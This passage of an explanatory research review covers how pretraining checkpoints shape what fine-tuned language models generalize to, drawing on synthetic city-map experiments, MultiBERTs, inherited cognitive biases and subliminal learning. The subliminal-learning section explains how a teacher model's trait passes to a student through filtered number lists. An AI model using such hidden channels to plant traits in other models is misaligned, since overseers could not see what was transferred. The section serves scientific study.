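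Jiang and colleagues also ran two controls that the image-shuffling experiment lacked, using two-layer models and tasks such as addition, sorting and finding one item in a long list. When they shuffled the symbols within each procedural pretraining sequence, which preserved symbol frequencies but destroyed the structure, the benefit disappeared. When they shuffled the learned weights within each layer, which preserved the weights' scale, accuracy dropped sharply. In these models, neither symbol frequencies nor weight scale could account for the benefit.

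This result differs clearly from the 39% that Wu and colleagues recovered with statistics alone. The difference may come from the models, since a network with poorly scaled initial weights can benefit more from a better scale. The tasks also differed. Testing shuffled weights in the larger models would give more evidence about ordinary pretraining.

The layers that carried the benefit depended on the task. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. To locate the benefit, Jiang and colleagues transferred only one kind of layer from the warm-up and gave the other kind new random weights:

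| Later task or data | Layers that carried most of the benefit |
|---|---|
| Most of the small algorithmic tasks | Attention |
| Addition with the digits in reverse order | MLP |
| Computer code without comments | Attention |
| Natural language | MLP |
| Code with comments, and mathematics problems in words | Both |

The result for natural language is surprising, because researchers usually associate MLP layers with stored facts, and procedural data contains no facts about the world. Some transferred layers also hurt performance: after a warm-up on copying, transferring only the attention layers gave a score 80 percentage points higher at finding an item in a list than transferring all the layers. Pretraining can evidently leave a network with both useful and unhelpful structure.

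Studies disagree about which kind of artificial data works best and whether it reliably helps. Ri and Tsuruoka found in 2022 that nested dependencies between symbols helped more than flat ones, but in 2025 Kumar and colleagues got better results from dependencies that cross. *Logic Before Language* (2026) argues for formal derivations. Another group found in 2025 that some artificial languages gave models richer token embeddings without any direct benefit for English. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) lists conflicting results and warns that the procedure does not always help. The 33% saving that Hu and colleagues reported for their billion-weight model comes from a single run.

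## How much of a fine-tuned model's generalization is settled by pretraining?

The pretrained checkpoint largely determines how well a fine-tuned model generalizes in small synthetic models, but less so in BERT. The 100 BERT runs that split into two clusters on MNLI all started from one checkpoint, so they don't show what a different checkpoint would have changed. To find out, researchers have to pretrain the same model several times with different random seeds and fine-tune each checkpoint on the same task.

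### 278 checkpoints of one small model

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 six-layer transformers that differed only in initial weights and data order. They made this many pretraining runs practical by using an artificial world of 5,175 cities. The pretraining text consists of geometric statements, such as the distance between two cities. It refers to cities only by identification codes and never gives their coordinates, so the model has to learn an internal map from the statements.

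They then fine-tuned each model on the new task of giving the angle between two line segments, each joining two cities. An answer within 10 degrees counted as correct. The four cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all outside them, while the test questions combined cities from both groups. A model with a separate map for each group could fit the training examples and still fail this test.

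The final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Always answering with the most common angle would score 0.10. Models whose pretraining never related the two groups scored up to 0.20, so Yang and Park counted only scores above 0.205 as generalization, and 216 of the 278 models did not score that high. Median accuracy on new questions from within one group was 0.89, so most of these models did learn the fine-tuning task.

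Pretraining loss poorly predicted which checkpoints would generalize well. Of the 27 with the lowest loss, only two were among the 15 best at generalizing. In a stricter comparison, Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of the models once each had reached the same pretraining loss, and the scores still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

To compare the effects of the two seeds, they fine-tuned seven of the checkpoints 14 times each, changing only the order of the fine-tuning data:

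| Checkpoint's group | Lowest score | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.336 | 0.392 | 0.446 |
| Good | 0.315 | 0.342 | 0.355 |
| Borderline | 0.169 | 0.228 | 0.347 |
| Borderline | 0.139 | 0.231 | 0.308 |
| Borderline | 0.093 | 0.129 | 0.308 |
| Poor | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.098 |
| Poor | 0.066 | 0.084 | 0.098 |

The good and poor checkpoints never changed places, but a borderline checkpoint could end up on either side of the threshold. The pretraining seed accounted for 90% of the variance in this table, but that figure is inflated because Yang and Park chose the seven checkpoints to cover the whole range. In a random sample of 43 checkpoints with ten runs each, the seed accounted for 74%.

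Neither the initial weights nor the data order alone made a checkpoint score well. When Yang and Park recombined the initial weights and data orders of ten models, a model's original score did not predict how well its initial weights would do with a different data order, or its data order with different initial weights.

All these scores are the highest accuracy a run reached during fine-tuning, and some runs later lost accuracy. One of the three best checkpoints must have peaked at 0.40 or more, but it ended ordinary fine-tuning at 0.23 or less. Adding a penalty for changing the model's internal features raised its final score to at least 0.30. The same penalty left two poor checkpoints near chance. The checkpoint therefore seems to limit how accurate the model can become, while the fine-tuning procedure affects how much of that accuracy it keeps.

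### Supplying a better map

The differences between checkpoints could come from their internal maps or from something else that varies with the seed. Yang and Park tested this by giving models the true map. They converted each city's coordinates into a vector and added it to the model's internal signals wherever the city appeared, throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, accuracy stayed at 0.17, so a consistent label for each city was not enough to improve it.

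A correct map supplied from outside is therefore sufficient. But these models used the supplied coordinates instead of learning their own map, and their accuracy fell to chance or below when the researchers removed the coordinates at test time. The experiment does not establish that differences between learned maps explain the original range of scores.

For that, Yang and Park copied a good model's internal features into poor models. Let h(x) be the features after the fifth of the six layers when the model reads text x. They continued pretraining the poor model, the recipient, with an added loss that pulls its features toward those of the good model, the teacher:

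‖h(x) of recipient − h(x) of teacher‖²

They then fine-tuned the recipient with this loss still active. For comparison, they trained recipients to match the teacher's output probabilities for each possible next character.

| Procedure | Recipient A | Recipient B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Matching the teacher's outputs | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Matching its outputs with five times the weight | 0.11 | 0.10 |
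| Matching its features only before fine-tuning | 0.20, then 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Matching its features before and during fine-tuning | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Matching the outputs brought the recipients' predictions closer to the teacher's but did not improve generalization. Evidently, two models can behave almost alike on the pretraining text and still differ in what they can learn next.

The fourth row of the table complicates the paper's conclusion that the pretrained features determine the outcome. The recipients in that row were trained to match the good model's features before fine-tuning, but ordinary fine-tuning lost most or all of the benefit. Perhaps they didn't match the features closely enough, or perhaps the weights that produce the features also matter. Keeping the benefit required continued guidance from the teacher model during fine-tuning, which an ordinary good checkpoint does not need.

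In a shorter experiment with 29 teachers, recipients gained more from teachers that generalized well when fine-tuned with the penalty on changing their features. A teacher's score under ordinary fine-tuning did not predict the recipients' gains (the correlation was −0.21). The features seem to determine generalization most clearly when fine-tuning cannot change them much.

Some omissions in pretraining were also hard to repair later. Yang and Park pretrained models on text that never related the Americas to the rest of the world. None of 30 fine-tuning runs from these models passed the threshold, and neither did any of 25 runs where the missing statements were added only after pretraining. Copying features from a model trained on the two regions together raised the score of one model pretrained without those statements from 0.08 to 0.32.

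### The same test in Pythia

Pythia, a family of open language models, includes ten versions of its 160-million-weight model and ten of its 410-million-weight model, each pretrained with a different seed. Yang and Park fine-tuned these models on facts about invented people, such as which city a person lives in and which country that city is in. They then asked the models which country a person lives in, using people for whom the models had seen both facts but never the combined question.

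The weakest version of the 160-million-parameter model reached an accuracy of 0.222 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.256 when its features were kept close to their pretrained state, and 0.403 when they were pulled toward those of a stronger version. The last two procedures both restrict how the features change, so comparing them isolates the effect of the stronger version's features. There were only four runs of each kind, but every run with the stronger version's features beat every run without them.

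Copying features from layer 20 or 22 of 24 gave similar results in the larger models. One recipient's accuracy rose from 0.278 to between 0.47 and 0.56. An earlier attempt, using layers 8 and 12 and a stronger pull, did no better than keeping the recipient's own features. The method therefore works in real language models, but only with suitable settings.

These results are weaker evidence that the pretraining seed determines the outcome of ordinary fine-tuning in Pythia. Yang and Park compared the ten versions of each size using only one fine-tuning seed. They also chose the larger teachers by their scores with restricted features, and one of these "strong" teachers scored only 0.30 under ordinary fine-tuning, about the same as the weakest of the ten. They acknowledge that their main causal results are synthetic and that they found no reliable way to recognize a good checkpoint from its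 features alone.

### Pretraining BERT 25 times

Similar evidence for BERT is older. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, released 25 BERT checkpoints that differed in their initial weights and data order. They fine-tuned each one five times on several tasks and counted how often two fine-tuned models gave different answers:

| Test data | Two runs from one checkpoint | Two runs from different checkpoints |
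|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 6.4% | 9.9% |
| HANS pairs on which the heuristics fail | 11.7% | 18.1% |
| QQP | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| CoLA | 8.5% | 10.3% |

Changing the checkpoint increased disagreement on every dataset. The increase was largest on HANS, where accuracy varied by nearly 20 percentage points depending on the pretraining seed. Sellam and colleagues recommend testing several pretraining runs, especially when studying generalization outside the training distribution.

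However, most of the disagreement remained when runs shared a checkpoint. On both MNLI and HANS, two runs from the same checkpoint disagreed about 65% as often as two runs from different checkpoints. When answers have two options, as on HANS, this ratio is also the share of the variance in individual answers that remains when the checkpoint is fixed, so the checkpoint would account for about 35% of the variance. Both kinds of disagreement were more common on HANS than on MNLI, but the checkpoint's share was no larger.

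The 35% is for individual questions, while the 74% for the city models is for accuracy on the whole test, so the two are not directly comparable. Random differences on individual questions partly cancel in an average, so the checkpoint's share of the variance in BERT's accuracy could be higher than 35%. The fine-tuning seed also controls more in BERT, where it usually sets both the data order and the random initial weights of a new output layer, which the city models did not have.

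The pretraining seed had a clearer effect in a test of gender bias. The task was to decide which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to, and the bias score was the correlation between a model's choices and the actual proportions of men and women in each occupation. Average accuracy hardly varied between checkpoints, but the bias score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7.

Sellam and colleagues trained five classifiers on each checkpoint and averaged their scores. The averages had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.05 when they grouped the classifiers at random. But they kept BERT's weights frozen and trained only the classifier on top, which limited how much later training could change the result. Another 50,000 steps of pretraining on text with the gendered pronouns swapped reduced the bias, lowering the average score from 0.42 to 0.26.

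### Cognitive biases in larger models

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) asked where language models get tendencies that resemble human cognitive biases. One example is anchoring, in which mentioning an irrelevant number shifts the answer toward that number. They measured 32 such biases by comparing a model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to a version designed to trigger the bias.

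Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, using LoRA and three seeds per combination. Developers had originally tuned OLMo on Tulu-2 and T5 on Flan, so the other two combinations swapped the datasets. The tuned models' biases grouped more by pretrained model than by instruction dataset, which suggests that they came more from pretraining.

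For some biases, the original fine-tuned models leaned in opposite directions. On the tendency to overvalue guaranteed outcomes, OLMo scored −0.13 and T5 scored 0.17. After the fine-tuning datasets were swapped, most models kept the sign associated with their pretrained model. OLMo had scored 0.00 before any fine-tuning, so a tendency inherited from pretraining may become visible only after fine-tuning.

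The models did cluster by pretrained model, but only loosely. The silhouette score, which is 1 for compact, well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.104 when models were grouped by pretrained model and 0.028 when they were grouped by instruction dataset. Models with different pretraining were only about 12% farther apart in their bias scores than models with the same pretraining.

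The result shows that something about the base model mattered more than the choice between the two instruction datasets. It does not measure the effect of the pretraining seed, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size, architecture and pretraining data. LoRA could have contributed to the result by limiting how much fine-tuning changed the models, but Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned.

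### Subliminal learning

A checkpoint can also affect what a model learns from a given dataset. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from data that seem unrelated to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers.
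2. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favorite animal.

After training on the teacher's outputs, the student sometimes names cats far more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found this only when the teacher and student shared a base model. Their theoretical explanation is that small changes to identical models affect the same weights in related ways.

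Suppose both models start with weights θ, and training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the table of how each output on the number lists responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

student's change ≈ ηJᵀJΔ

Multiplying this by the teacher's change gives

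Δ · (student's change) ≈ η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction whenever the teacher's change affects the number lists, and it never moves against that direction. If the teacher's change was a gradient step that lowered some loss, such as the loss for naming cats, the student's step lowers that loss too, even though none of the student's training examples are about cats.

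A model with two weights, u and v, both starting at zero, shows why the shared base matters. Its preference for cats is u, and its number output is u + v. Training the teacher on cats raises u to 0.2, and so its number output to 0.2. A student trained by gradient descent to match this output ends at u = 0.1 and v = 0.1, with half the teacher's preference for cats. But if different pretraining had made the student's number output v − u, the same training would end at u = −0.1 and v = 0.1, and the student's preference for cats would fall.

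The argument covers one small step, but real fine-tuning takes many. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps need not stay aligned with the teacher's change, especially if the teacher has moved far from the shared start. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) tests whether the alignment persists when small networks train on handwritten digits. In the procedure with the cats, an instruction changes the teacher's outputs without changing its weights, so the proof applies only if the instruction acts much like a small change in the weights.

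Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief and colleagues transferred a preference for wolves to Qwen2.5-7B, which mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After fine-tuning with rank-32 LoRA, the share rose to 50.4% when the test used the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) as the fine-tuning. Without that prompt, it was 12.9%. The effect was weaker at much lower and higher ranks, and it disappeared with full fine-tuning. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) likewise found that full fine-tuning usually produced no subliminal learning, but LoRA or a penalty on changing the model could produce strong transfer.

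Researchers disagree about whether the teacher and student must share a base model for a trait to transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must, because the student can recover the trait only if its weights link traits to number patterns in the same way as the teacher's. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer without LoRA between models that differed in initial weights, pretraining data, size and architecture. It studied base language models rather than chat models, which may explain some of the difference. If its results hold, a shared checkpoint can help a trait transfer but is not required.

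Yang and Park failed to improve recipients by matching outputs, which they see as consistent with subliminal learning because their teachers and recipients came from different pretraining runs. The comparison is plausible but loose, because the student in subliminal learning directly displays the trait it picks up, such as a liking for an animal, whereas Yang and Park's recipients needed an ability to generalize after further training.

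### How can one checkpoint still lead to two strategies?

Even if the checkpoint matters this much, BERT runs from a single checkpoint still split into groups that treat word order differently. One interpretation is that a checkpoint determines which strategies fine-tuning can reach, but not which of them a run learns when the checkpoint is borderline. The fine-tuning seed would then matter a great deal for some checkpoints and very little for others, as it did for the city models. If so, the original BERT checkpoint is borderline for MNLI, while RoBERTa's may not be, since its runs showed no clear clusters.

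No study has tested this interpretation, and the borderline city models support it only partly. Their scores varied more between fine-tuning runs, but the published ranges and medians do not show whether the runs formed two groups or were spread evenly. A checkpoint might instead make some outcomes more likely without ruling any out, and fourteen runs would often miss a strategy that appears in one run out of 50. The outcomes a checkpoint can reach also depend on the fine-tuning method, since restricting changes to the features was enough to improve some of the city models.

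None of these studies of different checkpoints bases its conclusions on loss barriers. Yang and Park mention linear connectivity only as related work, and Sellam and colleagues compare the models' answers and scores. Itzhak and colleagues compare bias scores, and they could not have interpolated between the weights of OLMo and T5 because the two models have different architectures. Even between two BERT checkpoints pretrained with different seeds, a barrier could merely reflect a different ordering of the neurons.

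Comparing runs from the same checkpoint would avoid that problem. One could fine-tune each of the 25 BERT checkpoints many times on MNLI, measure the convexity gaps between its runs, and see how their HANS scores are distributed. If the interpretation is right, some checkpoints should produce two groups of runs with different HANS scores, and others should produce only one. If every checkpoint produced the same two groups in similar proportions, the split would more likely come from the task or from fine-tuning.
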